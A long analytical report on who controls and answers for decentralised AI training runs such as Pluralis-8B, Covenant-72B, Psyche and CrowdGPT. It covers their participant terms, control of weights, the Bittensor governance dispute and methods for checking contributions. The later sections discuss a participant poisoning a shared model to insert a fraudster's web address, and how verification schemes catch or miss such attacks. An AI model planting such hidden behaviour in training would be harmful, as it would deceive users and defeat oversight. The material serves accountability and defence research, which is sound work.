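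Psyche also gives participants jobs that BOINC would leave to the project. Some participants check that others are doing their share. After each stretch of training, some upload the latest checkpoint to Hugging Face, where newcomers can download it. A BOINC volunteer only has to send results back to the scientists. A Psyche participant who uploads a checkpoint helps distribute the model, so it will be harder for her to say that she only lent a graphics card.

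The developer Vxtzq runs CrowdGPT, a small project that releases its model under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) licence. This standard open-source licence lets anyone use, change or sell the released work, and it excludes the author's liability for any damage. The model's weights are still random. The project's stated aim is an "open model", but the model card does not specify who will own or publish the trained version.

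The table compares what the scientific projects and the three AI networks tell their volunteers. For the networks, it covers Pluralis's joining guide, Psyche's launch description and CrowdGPT's model card.

| Subject | Scientific projects | Pluralis | Psyche | CrowdGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's permission | Folding@home and NFS@Home require it | No rule; Pluralis explains how to rent a card | No rule | No rule |
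| Damage to the device | SIMAP warns of errors, hacking and overheating | No clause | No clause | MIT licence excludes the author's liability |
| Electricity and other costs | Volunteer pays | Participant pays any rental bill; no clause on electricity | No clause; Nous Research expects some people to leave for better-paid work | No clause |
| Choice of purpose | Volunteer picks a project and can sometimes refuse certain research | Company designs the model | Nous chose the first model and its data | Vxtzq designed the model |
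| Leaving | At any time; the server reissues the job | At any time, by stopping the program | At short notice, ideally between stretches of training | No clause |
| Ownership and release of the result | Public domain at World Community Grid | No clause | Nous planned to release two versions; no clause on ownership | MIT licence for the untrained weights |
| Later uses of the result | No limits at World Community Grid | No clause | No clause | CrowdGPT lists uses for which the untrained model is unsuitable |

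Nous Research has a general contract, its *Terms of Service*, but it may not apply to these participants. It covers the company's Portal website and whatever people obtain through it, so it fits customers much better than people who lend Psyche a graphics card. Users of the site must also accept any future changes to the terms, the kind of blanket consent that caused trouble for Juno.

The general law still applies where a project has no terms of its own, so the gaps in the table do not free anyone from legal duties. But they leave participants without useful warnings. The architecture firm's employee would find nothing in the three documents suggesting that she ask her employer first. The networks could fix this quickly by copying two sentences from Folding@home.

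Security is harder to copy. CrowdGPT publishes a fingerprint for each file of weights so that participants can check their download. The fingerprints will catch a corrupted file, but they are stored alongside the weights, so an attacker who could replace the weights could probably replace the fingerprints too. BOINC's signatures avoid this problem if the project keeps its key offline. Checking one participant's work against another's is also harder in training, because their computers can produce slightly different results from the same text even if neither cheats. When Nous launched Psyche, it called practical verification an open problem.

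### A result and a model

Even a network that adopted all of BOINC's rules would have a problem that BOINC's projects have mostly avoided, because scientific results seldom do anything by themselves. In 2015 a World Community Grid project on leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies, had ten promising compounds tested in the laboratory. Four looked encouraging, and in 2017 one almost completely cured the lesions in two out of five hamsters. In 2018 the researchers concluded that none of the ten worked well enough. Even a successful compound would have needed years of trials before any patient could take it, and companies and regulators would have had many chances to stop its development.

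The volunteer-computing project NFS@Home is named after the number field sieve, a method of factoring large numbers that can also break RSA encryption keys if they are short enough. Volunteers could in principle help to factor a number without realising that it was somebody's key. But they would be helping to attack only that key, and the project's organisers would have chosen it.

A language model is useful as soon as someone downloads it, and nobody has to choose its targets in advance. A person with the weights could use them to write both a school lesson and a fraudulent email, and the volunteers who trained the model would have no say in either. They could hardly be said to have accepted such uses unless the organisers had told them who would receive the weights and on what terms.

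A BOINC project's scientists could withhold a dangerous finding, because only the project has all the results and BOINC normally deletes a job's files from the volunteer's computer once the job is finished. Psyche's participants already have the weights, so Nous could not keep a dangerous model secret just by cancelling its release. The organisers of a run like this have to think about misuse before training starts.

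The American law is a good model for part of this, because it makes agencies explain the expected uses of the data while volunteers are deciding whether to join. Before a training run began, an AI network could similarly tell people what the model was for, who would be able to download the weights and what tests the model would have to pass. The network could also add a licence that banned fraud, but scammers would ignore it, so the tests would matter more. In a run like Psyche's, the operator would need to test early checkpoints, while it could still stop the training.

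## AI runs in which one organisation kept the controls

An operator can test early checkpoints and stop a bad training run only if the run depends on machines the operator controls. Most AI training runs that used outsiders' computers have depended on a single organisation in this way. That organisation chose the training text, admitted devices, kept the checkpoints, decided whether to publish the model, and often merged the devices' updates.

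These powers don't have to belong to one party. In the sahajBERT run, the volunteers' devices merged their own updates, and each device held the full model. Five years later, Pluralis Research gave the contributors to its much larger model far less power.

### Who trained Pluralis-8B

The start-up Pluralis had raised $7.6 million by March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Only the company's own machines took part in the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps. Pluralis then opened the run to outsiders, who contributed 330 nodes over the following weeks. Avraham and colleagues count 669 arrivals and 607 departures, counting machines again each time they rejoined or left.

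Pluralis let in about 60 outside nodes at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of those got a place at least once, typically after hours of waiting. The 330 nodes belonged to 176 people or groups, and Avraham and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that they do not personally know many of these participants.

Hundreds of outside nodes took part, and Pluralis kept its own nodes in a data centre throughout. Press coverage has exaggerated the outside contribution. Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes thousands of graphics cards and a run entirely outside corporate data centres.

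Many of the outside machines probably weren't home computers. Of the 330 nodes, 55% used gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest used workstation cards. By late June, only about 40% of the outside machines connected at any one time had gaming cards, and the L40S had become the most common card model.

The entry rules help explain this. A node needed 80 gigabytes of RAM, more than most gaming PCs have. The median node had 504 gigabytes, which is normal for a server but far more than home computers usually have. Pluralis says its runs combine home machines with ones from cloud companies and rental marketplaces, though it gives no breakdown.

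Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. The model had seven stages, and only Pluralis's machines ran the first and last, which accounted for 30% of the processing power during a stable stretch of the run. Each of the five middle stages had four Pluralis nodes and usually about a dozen from outsiders. The outsiders' share was therefore below 70%, and about 44% if Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those at the ends. A snapshot of the company's live dashboard from early in the run showed Pluralis providing 92% of the processing power.

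### What Pluralis could do and contributors couldn't

Pluralis trained the model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It divided the text into 10,080 pieces and gave each program that sent text through the stages three pieces at a time. The dashboard listed all of these programs as Pluralis's own. When a program ran out of text, the company stopped it and assigned it new pieces. Pluralis could therefore have switched to different text partway through training without giving contributors a vote.

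A service called the Authorizer controlled admission. It could check that a computer had enough memory and a fast enough connection, that other nodes could reach it, and that it was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. If the computer passed, the Authorizer assigned it to a stage and issued a short-lived digital credential, which other nodes could verify for themselves. Pluralis could remove a computer just by refusing to renew its credential, and could also bar the account behind the computer. Staff could change the entry requirements during training.

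The run admitted participants automatically, and Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless, but its operator set the rules and could remove people. Location could also keep people out, because nodes had to respond within 80 milliseconds. In its joining guide for a later run, Pluralis warns that machines outside North America are routinely rejected for this reason.

None of the Authorizer's checks establishes whether the host has agreed. But Pluralis's database links each account to its nodes, so the company could spot anyone who suddenly brought in forty machines. It has some reason to look because, like the projects that ranked McOwen and Niesluchowski, it rewards people for contributing more. Pluralis's *Running Agora* describes points for computing and for being present, and the dashboard ranks contributors.

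Pluralis also controlled how contributors' work entered the shared model. Each node adjusted its own copy of one stage. Every 20 steps, Pluralis's nodes averaged 5% of the weights across all the nodes in a stage, a different 5% each time, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps. Contributors' nodes sent in their weights but did not calculate the averages. A new node's weights did not affect the averages for its first 500 steps, or about seven hours, while its out-of-date copy caught up.

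Pluralis had a good engineering reason for this. If a contributor's machine disappeared while calculating part of an average, every other node in the stage would miss that part of the update. But the arrangement also let Pluralis leave out a contributor's weights. The company had not yet built much protection against participants who join to disrupt training, and its *Overview* lists such defences as future work.

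Another Pluralis program, the Health Monitor, kept the only full history of who had taken part. Nodes listed themselves in a shared directory, but their entries vanished soon after they left. The monitor regularly copied the directory into the company's database. It was offline for a while in May, before any outsiders had joined. If the architecture firm wanted to know whether its workstation had been in the run on a particular weekend, it might find traces on the machine, but otherwise it would have to ask Pluralis.

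Pluralis also had far more power to stop the run than the outside contributors did. Around step 40,000, many contributors' nodes left at the same time, perhaps because one person withdrew a group of machines or a rental company had an outage. The model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Even if every outsider had left, Pluralis's four nodes in each middle stage could have continued the run, though more slowly. The run could not have continued without Pluralis, whose machines took in text at the first stage, calculated the error at the last stage and averaged the weights.

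Suppose a contributor had learned halfway through the run that the model was becoming alarmingly good at writing scam emails. She could have unplugged her machine, but someone from the queue would probably have replaced her by the evening. She could also have told Pluralis or warned other contributors. Pluralis could have ended the run that afternoon, so if anyone had a duty to stop it, that duty fell mainly on the company.

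### Did anyone have the whole model?

Avraham and colleagues say that with their system "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors. Each node held one stage, and contributors never received the first or last stage, which together contained 12 of the model's 32 layers. A contributor who joined repeatedly might have collected several middle stages, since 106 of the 208 admitted addresses were admitted more than once. But the Authorizer chose the stage each time, and the contributor would still have lacked the first and last stages.

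The Pluralis run split the model into seven stages, so no single computer needed to hold all of it during training. But the company had nodes in every stage, and they saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, which comes to about 120 sets of weights over 60,000 steps. With access to that storage, Pluralis could put the seven parts together.

The stages kept their own step counts, which had drifted up to 540 steps apart by the end, so one could object that the parts did not quite match. The gap was less than 1% of the run, and Avraham and colleagues describe it as a difference in counting, since every stage had processed the same text. Pluralis had the same problem in its previous run, Node0-7.5B, and dealt with it by matching checkpoints by the time they were saved instead of by step number, according to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. The company also wanted to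 move the checkpoints into ordinary training software for testing and further training, which would mean assembling the complete model.

Pluralis could assemble the final version of the model whenever it liked. Whether or not it ever did, it could also leak the model, sell it or lose it to a hacker who broke into the storage. The claim describes what the design could achieve if different parties ran the stages and nobody collected the checkpoints. For Pluralis-8B, it would be fairer to say that no contributor ever had the full weights.

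Keeping the weights from contributors has a safety benefit. In a data-parallel run, a single careless or malicious participant can publish the model. Pluralis could have withheld a dangerous model by keeping its storage private, but everyone has to trust Pluralis to make that choice. Avraham and colleagues point to a further design in which nobody could extract the weights from a node. If nobody kept checkpoints either, no single company could leak the model, but a regulator that wanted it tested or deleted would have no obvious person or organisation to contact.

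Avraham and colleagues present their system as a route to "collectively owned" models. Contributors to Pluralis-8B received points, a place in the rankings and thanks in the acknowledgements. Pluralis has published its code, but its account of the run describes no release of the weights and no way for contributors to decide what happens to them. Whatever the legal position, the company in practice has the rights usually associated with ownership.

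### How control moved towards the centre

Contributors had more to do in Node0-7.5B, which Pluralis ran in September 2025. All the nodes in a stage shared the averaging. With three nodes, each would average a third of the numbers and send the result to the other two. This often went wrong. Machines dropped out halfway through, and according to Snewin, some nodes managed to average with only a tenth of their peers. In Pluralis-8B, the company used its own machines for the averaging.

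Node0 was also easier to join. Many participants had connections slower than 100 megabits a second, half the speed Pluralis-8B required. Snewin counts 303 active participants but also mentions more than 1,700 graphics cards. That would be almost six cards each, unless the larger figure includes machines that joined and later left. The run processed only 36.6 billion tokens in just over three weeks, compared with about 500 billion in 40 days for Pluralis-8B.

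The next run, Pluralis-13B, was a short test in September 2026 that processed 62.4 billion tokens. According to Pluralis's *Training Architecture*, nodes now pass their results directly to the next stage, whereas in Pluralis-8B every result went back through one of the company's routing programs. But the shared directory, which the nodes used to maintain together, is now a central database on Pluralis's own infrastructure. Nodes use it to find each other, report progress and arrange averaging.

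The volunteers' connections slowed the old directory, and lookups took nine or ten times as long once outsiders joined Pluralis-8B. A central database is the obvious solution, but a government could easily interrupt a run built around one company's database. That conflicts with the company's ambitions, since Pluralis says in its overview of the system that training should be able to continue, more slowly, if a government suddenly revoked cloud contracts.

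Averaging and the directory were both centralised because unreliable home connections made it hard for contributors to share the work. A run without an operator would need another way to deal with those connections. Covenant-72B, a much larger run that pays its contributors through a blockchain, is one attempt to rely less on trusted machines. For now, engineers who want a run to finish have a strong incentive to keep the most important jobs for themselves.

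Pluralis may not have this control when other people use its software. It has published its code, and Avraham and colleagues explain that the programs that hold stages and route text are enough to train a model. The Authorizer, the monitor and the dashboard are extra services, so another group could leave them out and start a run with no admission checks or membership records. Pluralis would then be only the protocol developer, without the controls it had over Pluralis-8B. It could not stop the run or find out who was in it, so its responsibility would have to rest on what it had released and what it could have foreseen.

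### Renting data-centre cards for INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, in 2024 on data-centre hardware rather than home computers. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reports that the machines were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only through the company's platform, by renting Nvidia H100 data-centre cards that Prime Intellect had selected. In its guide to joining runs of this kind, Spheron, which rents out graphics cards, likewise assumes groups of eight H100s with very fast connections between them.

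Tom's Guide gives the price as around $20 an hour, so supporting the run for a weekend would have cost about $960. People who did this weren't lending a computer. They were doing something closer to donating money, which the company turned into computing on machines it had already approved. It is therefore unlikely that anyone used an employer's hardware without permission, although someone could have paid with an employer's credit card without permission.

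Prime Intellect also chose the data and the model's design. INTELLECT-1 was more like sahajBERT than Pluralis-8B in that the nodes averaged their updates with one another and each had the full weights. A participant with full access to a rented node could have copied the weights, but that mattered less because Prime Intellect planned to publish them anyway. It released the finished model, the training data and intermediate checkpoints, and after that it could no longer withdraw the model.

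According to Epoch AI's figures, about 80% of the computing by INTELLECT-2's roughly 800 nodes went into writing reasoning traces, a step that changed no weights. Dividing responsibility for the run by electricity or computing time would give most of it to people who had no direct control over the model.

The model had 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, while an RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. To run the model at full precision, a trace writer therefore needed a large data-centre card or several gaming cards working together. Someone with a single gaming card would have had to compress the model heavily or keep part of it in much slower memory. The run was open to a wider range of equipment than INTELLECT-1, but it would be misleading to describe its 800 contributors as people lending ordinary gaming PCs.

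### CrowdGPT and its one server

CrowdGPT, developed by Vxtzq, was at the other end of the scale. According to one report from December 2026, it had eight contributors in three countries. Its server crashed when a surge of new users arrived, which showed that the project depended on a machine that one person could switch off. It therefore had an operator, even though it was tiny and informal.

Vxtzq can also change the model's design. According to CrowdGPT, a later release may use a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This would change the size of the model's vocabulary, and training would have to start again from random weights. The volunteers could lose months of work because of a decision they had no part in.

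The model card also gives two sizes for the model, 657 million weights and 502 million. The published design adds up to 657 million. The same design would have 502 million with the smaller vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, so that figure is probably left over from an earlier version. The mistake is harmless, but it could make a volunteer doubt that she had downloaded the right file.

Vxtzq's control is weaker than Pluralis's in one important way, because anyone can download the complete starting model and the client software. If Vxtzq shut down the server because the model had become dangerous, a participant with a recent copy could set up another server and continue training. The eight contributors might not do this, but somebody probably would if there were eight thousand.

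### Who held which controls

The table covers the four runs for which the division of powers is clearest. The CrowdGPT entry describes the project before it had produced a trained model.

| Control | sahajBERT | INTELLECT-1 | Pluralis-8B | CrowdGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Volunteers' own machines and free cloud accounts | Rented data-centre cards | Gaming, workstation and data-centre cards, plus Pluralis's own nodes | Volunteers' computers |
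| Choice of model and data | Researchers | Prime Intellect | Pluralis | Vxtzq designed the model; the card names no training data |
| Admission | Researchers' list of approved participants | Prime Intellect's platform | Pluralis's Authorizer | CrowdGPT's client and server |
| Merging updates | Volunteers' devices | The nodes, with one another | Pluralis's nodes only | CrowdGPT's training system |
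| Access to all the weights | Every volunteer, and whoever ran the backbone computers | Every node, and later the public | Pluralis | Anyone, for the starting weights |
| Power to stop the run | Researchers, though volunteers kept their copies | Prime Intellect | Pluralis | Vxtzq, unless someone set up another server |
| Publication | Researchers | Prime Intellect | Pluralis's decision; no release described | Vxtzq published the starting weights |

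## AI runs that pay contributors through a blockchain

The people who lent computers to sahajBERT got nothing in return, and Pluralis gave its contributors points. Contributors to Covenant-72B, a language model that the company Covenant AI introduced in March 2026, earned tokens, a kind of digital money that they could sell. The training run used Bittensor, a network with its own blockchain. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to apply the mechanics of Bitcoin to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor pays people whose computers do AI work, much as Bitcoin pays those whose computers process and secure its transactions.

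### How Bittensor assigns, scores and pays for work

Bittensor has room for 128 subnets, each a separate competition with its own task and token. The subnet's owner decides the task and how to judge it. Miners do the work on computers they own or rent, and validators check the work and score each miner. Stakers do no computing but put tokens behind a validator, which gives the validator's scores more weight and earns the stakers part of its pay.

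A subnet normally pays out every 72 minutes. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, a subnet on the default settings can release 360 of its tokens in that time. About 65 go to the owner and 148 to the miners, and the validators and their stakers share another 148.

The blockchain combines the validators' scores to divide the miners' part of the pay. Suppose a validator with 40% of the stake gives 60% of its points to one miner, perhaps a friend. Two other validators, with 35% and 25% of the stake, give that miner 20% and 10%. The blockchain finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, which here is 20%, and lowers any higher score to that level. In Bittensor's worked example, which has two other miners, the favoured miner gets 26% of the miners' pay instead of 33.5%. The rule stops one validator from rewarding its friends, but it can't stop a group that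 holds more than half of the stake from doing so.

Subnets also compete with each other for TAO, the network's main token. Bittensor creates about 3,600 TAO a day, worth roughly a million dollars at April 2026 prices, and adds it to the pools where people trade subnet tokens. A subnet that receives more TAO can support a higher price for its own token, so its miners' pay is worth more.

The table gives the closest equivalents among the roles in other training runs.

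| Bittensor role | Default share of the subnet's tokens | Closest role in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet owner | 18% | Sponsor and protocol developer, and often operator |
| Miner | 41% | Participant |
| Validator | 41%, shared with stakers | Part of the operator |
| Staker | Paid from the validators' share | Part of the sponsor, because stakers help to fund the run |

### Who trained Covenant-72B

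Covenant AI owned subnet 3, known as Templar, and trained its model there. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. This implies roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used. The model scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, on a broad test of knowledge, but lower on some tests of common sense.

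Anyone could register on the subnet and send updates. At least 70 miners contributed during the run, though never more than 20 at once. In each round, a miner trained its own full copy of the model for 20 minutes and uploaded a compressed update to online storage. A validator running Covenant's scoring program, Gauntlet, then chose up to 20 updates, and every miner downloaded and applied them.

Gauntlet tested whether each update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. Each miner was assigned its own text to train on. If an update reduced the error more on other text than on the assigned text, Gauntlet gave it a negative score, because the miner had probably copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 miners trained for 20 minutes and sent in an update each round, and 17 of those updates were merged into the model.

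The miners used data-centre processors, not consumer hardware. Covenant expected each miner to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, so a full round would have used 160 or more. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* nevertheless describes "commodity hardware" and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the run to a modern Folding@home, which runs on ordinary home computers. Only the run's internet connections were ordinary, and Lidin and colleagues measured its efficiency with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second, about half the speed that Pluralis required.

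Gaming cards have since appeared elsewhere on Bittensor. In September 2026 the Chutes team announced that it had trained a model with 8 billion weights on RTX 5090s for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The cards could have been in homes or in a data centre.

Although anyone with the hardware could join, Covenant made the important decisions. It designed the model, chose the training text and prepared it for the miners to download. When fewer miners than expected took part, it lengthened the training schedule. It trained the chat version separately, after the miners had finished. Steeves also had some part in the rules, since he co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced Gauntlet. According to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, Will Squires, whose company runs rival subnets,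 said that Steeves had funded Templar and written its first incentive scheme.

Covenant was therefore the sponsor, the main protocol developer and, in most respects, the operator. It had less control over the weights than Pluralis did, because every miner held a full copy. If Covenant had abandoned the run halfway through, a few well-equipped miners could have continued it.

### Covenant leaves Bittensor

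On 9 April 2026, weeks after introducing the model alongside Steeves, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled the network was a lie and called its governance "decentralization theatre". He said that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own chat channels, deprecated the subnets' infrastructure without agreement, and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

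Steeves replied the next day that he did "not have the ability to suspend emissions," Bittensor's word for these payments. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because they weren't running and were withholding nearly all of their miners' pay. He said the sale had affected the subnets' payments only as anyone's would. He also said that he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts and that he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the network's governance.

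Gaspar reports in *State of Bittensor* that Covenant also sold all its subnet tokens, and that their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. Miners who had kept their pay in those tokens lost money because of a decision they had no say in.

### What the network's records can confirm

TAO Daily's article on the withheld pay, published on 1 April before the quarrel became public, supports part of Steeves's account. Subnet 3 had withheld half of its miners' pay during the training run. After the run, it withheld at least 95% because there was no model to train, and the rest went to the winner of a contest to write more efficient training code. The miners' pay had therefore nearly stopped under the subnet's own rules.

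Steeves was also right that a seller needed no special power to reduce a subnet's payments. From November 2025 to June 2026, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much TAO people staked in it and how much they withdrew, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*. But the formula averaged these flows over roughly 87 days, so a sale as small as the one Steeves described, less than 1% of what he said he had invested in Dare's teams, would normally have reduced payments slowly and would not have looked like a suspension.

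The people who control Bittensor's software could have stopped the payments more directly. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which built the network, control software upgrades and other privileged commands. The keyholders are known as the Triumvirate, and token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* describes a switch that lets whoever controls these keys cut off a subnet's new TAO. The page gives no date for the switch, so it may not have existed in April, but the keyholders could have added one through a software upgrade.

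In May, Steeves announced that Bittensor would begin blocking payments to selected subnets on the 26th, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*. The targets included subnets that had long withheld all their miners' pay and had no plan to restart. Less than seven weeks earlier, Steeves had denied being able to suspend payments. His denial could still have been literally true if he needed other keyholders to act.

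Dare's general complaint has more support than his specific accusation. In early 2026, Bittensor described itself in its own roadmap as "operationally centralized". But nothing in these records shows that Steeves suspended Covenant's payments or controlled the three keys. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of them, but Gaspar cites no records for this and discloses that he owns a business that benefits from interest in Bittensor.

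The dispute matters for responsibility because a run on Bittensor depends on both the subnet's owner, who directs the training, and the keyholders, who can cut off much of its money. If a subnet were training a model to write scam messages, the keyholders could cut off that money, but miners would still receive the subnet's own tokens, and training would continue for as long as those were worth having. Although this would be a slow way to stop a run, people who choose which subnets to block can't easily claim that they only provide a neutral platform.

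### The model and the miners since April

Covenant's departure did not affect access to the model, because the company had released the weights under the Apache licence. The licence lets anyone use and change them, and neither Covenant nor Bittensor can take them back. Dare promised new decentralised training projects outside Bittensor. Gaspar doubts that Covenant could easily bring its miners to them, since many may be anonymous.

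Steeves soon relaunched subnet 3 with a different training method. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Each miner downloaded the current best model, trained it further in any way they liked and submitted the result. A submission that predicted a sample of text clearly better than the current model became everyone's new starting point, which happened 203 times. The best version, with 8.6 billion weights, scored higher on average than Covenant-72B across 11 benchmarks, although it is about an eighth of the size.

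The Teutonic contest makes it easier to blame an individual miner than Covenant-72B did, because each winner chose its own training text and its entire model replaced the previous one. In Covenant-72B, Covenant chose the text, and the merged model changed by the average of up to 20 updates. A Teutonic miner could have mixed in thousands of fraudulent emails and still won, because the judges measured only how well the model predicted text. If the final model turned out to be unusually good at fraud, an investigator with copies of the successive winners could look for the one where the ability appeared.

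The organisers would still be responsible for running a contest that tested nothing else. Steeves is the first author of the technical report. The model card says no safety alignment is documented, and it doesn't identify the 12 datasets used for judging.

### Psyche and Hermes 4.3

Nous Research's Psyche network coordinates training through the Solana blockchain. Its first model, Consilience, was meant to train on 20 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with a Consilience checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The checkpoint scored 24% on a four-option multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing.

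Hermes 4.3 was more successful. Nous made it by further training Seed-OSS-36B-Base, an existing model with 36 billion weights, on 24 Psyche nodes. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, these nodes were in data centres, so this run did not use home computers either. The nodes sent their updates directly to one another instead of through the blockchain.

Nous also trained a second version of Hermes 4.3 conventionally, on centralised hardware. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests. Nous decided what both versions were for, and it promotes the model's results on RefusalBench, which tests how readily models comply with requests that others often refuse. If a scammer used Hermes 4.3 to write to a pensioner, Nous would be equally responsible for making the model so compliant whichever version the scammer had downloaded, because Nous made that decision whether or not a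 blockchain coordinated the training.

### From volunteer to supplier

Payment makes it harder for a contributor to say she only wanted to help science, but she could say she sold an ordinary service. People don't usually blame an electricity company when a criminal uses its power, even though the company profits from the sale.

Covenant's miners were closer to subcontractors making a part for a particular machine than to an electricity company. They ran Covenant's training program on text that Covenant assigned, and Gauntlet scored them on how much their updates improved the model. A subcontractor can reasonably be expected to ask what the machine is for, though Covenant's miners would have had little cause for alarm, since they were training a general-purpose model on web text.

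Payment also gives people a stronger reason to use machines that aren't theirs. The prize in the McOwen case was $1,000, whereas the leading miner in subnet 3's coding contest was earning about $5,000 a day, according to TAO Daily. A technician at a university with an idle B200 server could use it to join a run like Covenant's overnight and keep the tokens while the university paid for the electricity. Gauntlet, like Pluralis's admission checks, would not show whether the server's owner had agreed.

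### A public record of pseudonyms

Unlike Pluralis, Bittensor keeps a public record of registrations, scores and payments, which a subnet owner can't secretly delete. The university could use it to see when the technician had been mining and how much he had earned, but only if it knew which address was his, because the blockchain identifies miners by numbers and cryptographic keys, not names.

Even counting the miners is difficult. Lidin and colleagues counted identity numbers on the blockchain and found at least 70 miners. They say "at least" because a number can pass from one miner to another. But one company could also hold several numbers, so there could have been fewer than 70 independent contributors.

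Miners stored their updates in accounts with Cloudflare, an American internet company, rather than on the blockchain. Anyone investigating what a miner had contributed would therefore need those files as well as the payment record. The run was also less independent than the word "permissionless" suggests, because Cloudflare could have interrupted it by closing the accounts.

### Control through tokens

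Stakers help decide which subnets and miners receive money, but they don't yet govern Bittensor. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, which was not in effect by mid-2026, two of the three members of the Triumvirate would have to approve any major change. A group of up to 32 people could then block it by majority vote. Half of the seats would go to the largest eligible stakers and half to the owners of the highest-priced subnets. Miners would get no seats for their work. Steeves's June 2026 roadmap sets a target of full decentralisation by about December 2027, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*. Months earlier, the target had been the end of 2026.

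Tokens could also let someone take over a single subnet. After Covenant left, Steeves proposed a system called Conviction, in which people gain a stronger claim to a subnet by locking up more of its tokens for longer. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* puts the threshold for a takeover at 10% in a subnet more than a year old, although the keyholders would first have to enable takeovers. The rule should make it harder for an owner to sell their holdings and leave, as Covenant did. But anyone who bought enough tokens could also change a subnet's purpose, so miners would face the same risk as volunteers whose BOINC project changes hands.

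American courts have begun to consider whether token holders are legally liable for what their network does. Token holders' power varies greatly. Somebody who had bought $50 of tokens could not have changed anything about Covenant-72B. An investor who took over a subnet could choose its next model and training text, and would be as responsible for them as Covenant was for Covenant-72B, even without owning any graphics cards.

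## Tests of whether contributions can be checked and traced

Suppose Covenant-72B inserted a fraudster's web address into its answers about one bank. An investigator could reasonably suspect one of the miners who trained it, because researchers have shown that participants can deliberately corrupt shared training. But to blame a specific miner, the investigator would need evidence of what that miner's computer had done.

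Developers have built several ways to check contributions, mainly to decide whom to pay and whom to exclude. These checks are fairly good at catching machines that are idle, broken or obviously disruptive, but they provide much weaker evidence that a particular person planted a particular defect.

### Repeating the work

BOINC's method of giving two computers the same job and comparing the results works less well in AI training, where the results can differ even when both computers did the job properly. A graphics card rounds as it adds up many numbers, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds them, and that order may change each time. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, such as different card models and software versions, and notes that tiny differences can grow over a long calculation.

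*Verde* (2025) removes the random variation with a software library called RepOps. Several trainers do the same job, and if their results differ, a program called the referee settles the dispute. If each trainer records a fingerprint of the weights after each of 1,000 steps, the referee can compare the fingerprints at step 500, then at step 250 or 750, and so on, finding the first disagreement in about ten comparisons. It then recomputes only that step. This provides the best evidence of any of the methods, because it shows which trainer departed from the instructions and at which step.

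Checking work by duplicating it requires at least one honest trainer. Two trainers who collude, or who rent machines from the same faulty data centre, could return the same wrong answer. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, estimate that duplication also takes up half of a network's resources. Checking a random sample would use fewer resources, but they found that some attacks do serious damage within a few steps, before a sample is likely to catch them.

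Repeating a trainer's work also shows only that the trainer followed instructions. If Covenant itself had supplied text containing the fraudster's address, every honest miner would have produced a tainted update and passed the check.

### Scoring an update by its effect

Gauntlet, the program used to score updates for Covenant-72B, rates each one by its effect on the model. It can't require identical results, because miners are allowed to train on extra text or adjust their settings. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run that used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights.

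The validator measures the model's loss on some random text, applies a scaled-down version of one miner's update and measures the loss again:

score = loss before − loss after

A positive score means the update helped. Scores vary between rounds even when a miner changes nothing, so the validator uses them only to rank the miners it has just tested. A rating system designed for multiplayer games turns these rankings into a long-term rating. The validator multiplies this rating by a second number, which tracks whether the miner has been training on its assigned text and stays near zero if it hasn't. The validator also runs checks that take less compute, to see whether the update arrived on time and in the right format and whether the miner's copy of the model is up to date. Each failed check cuts the second number by a quarter.

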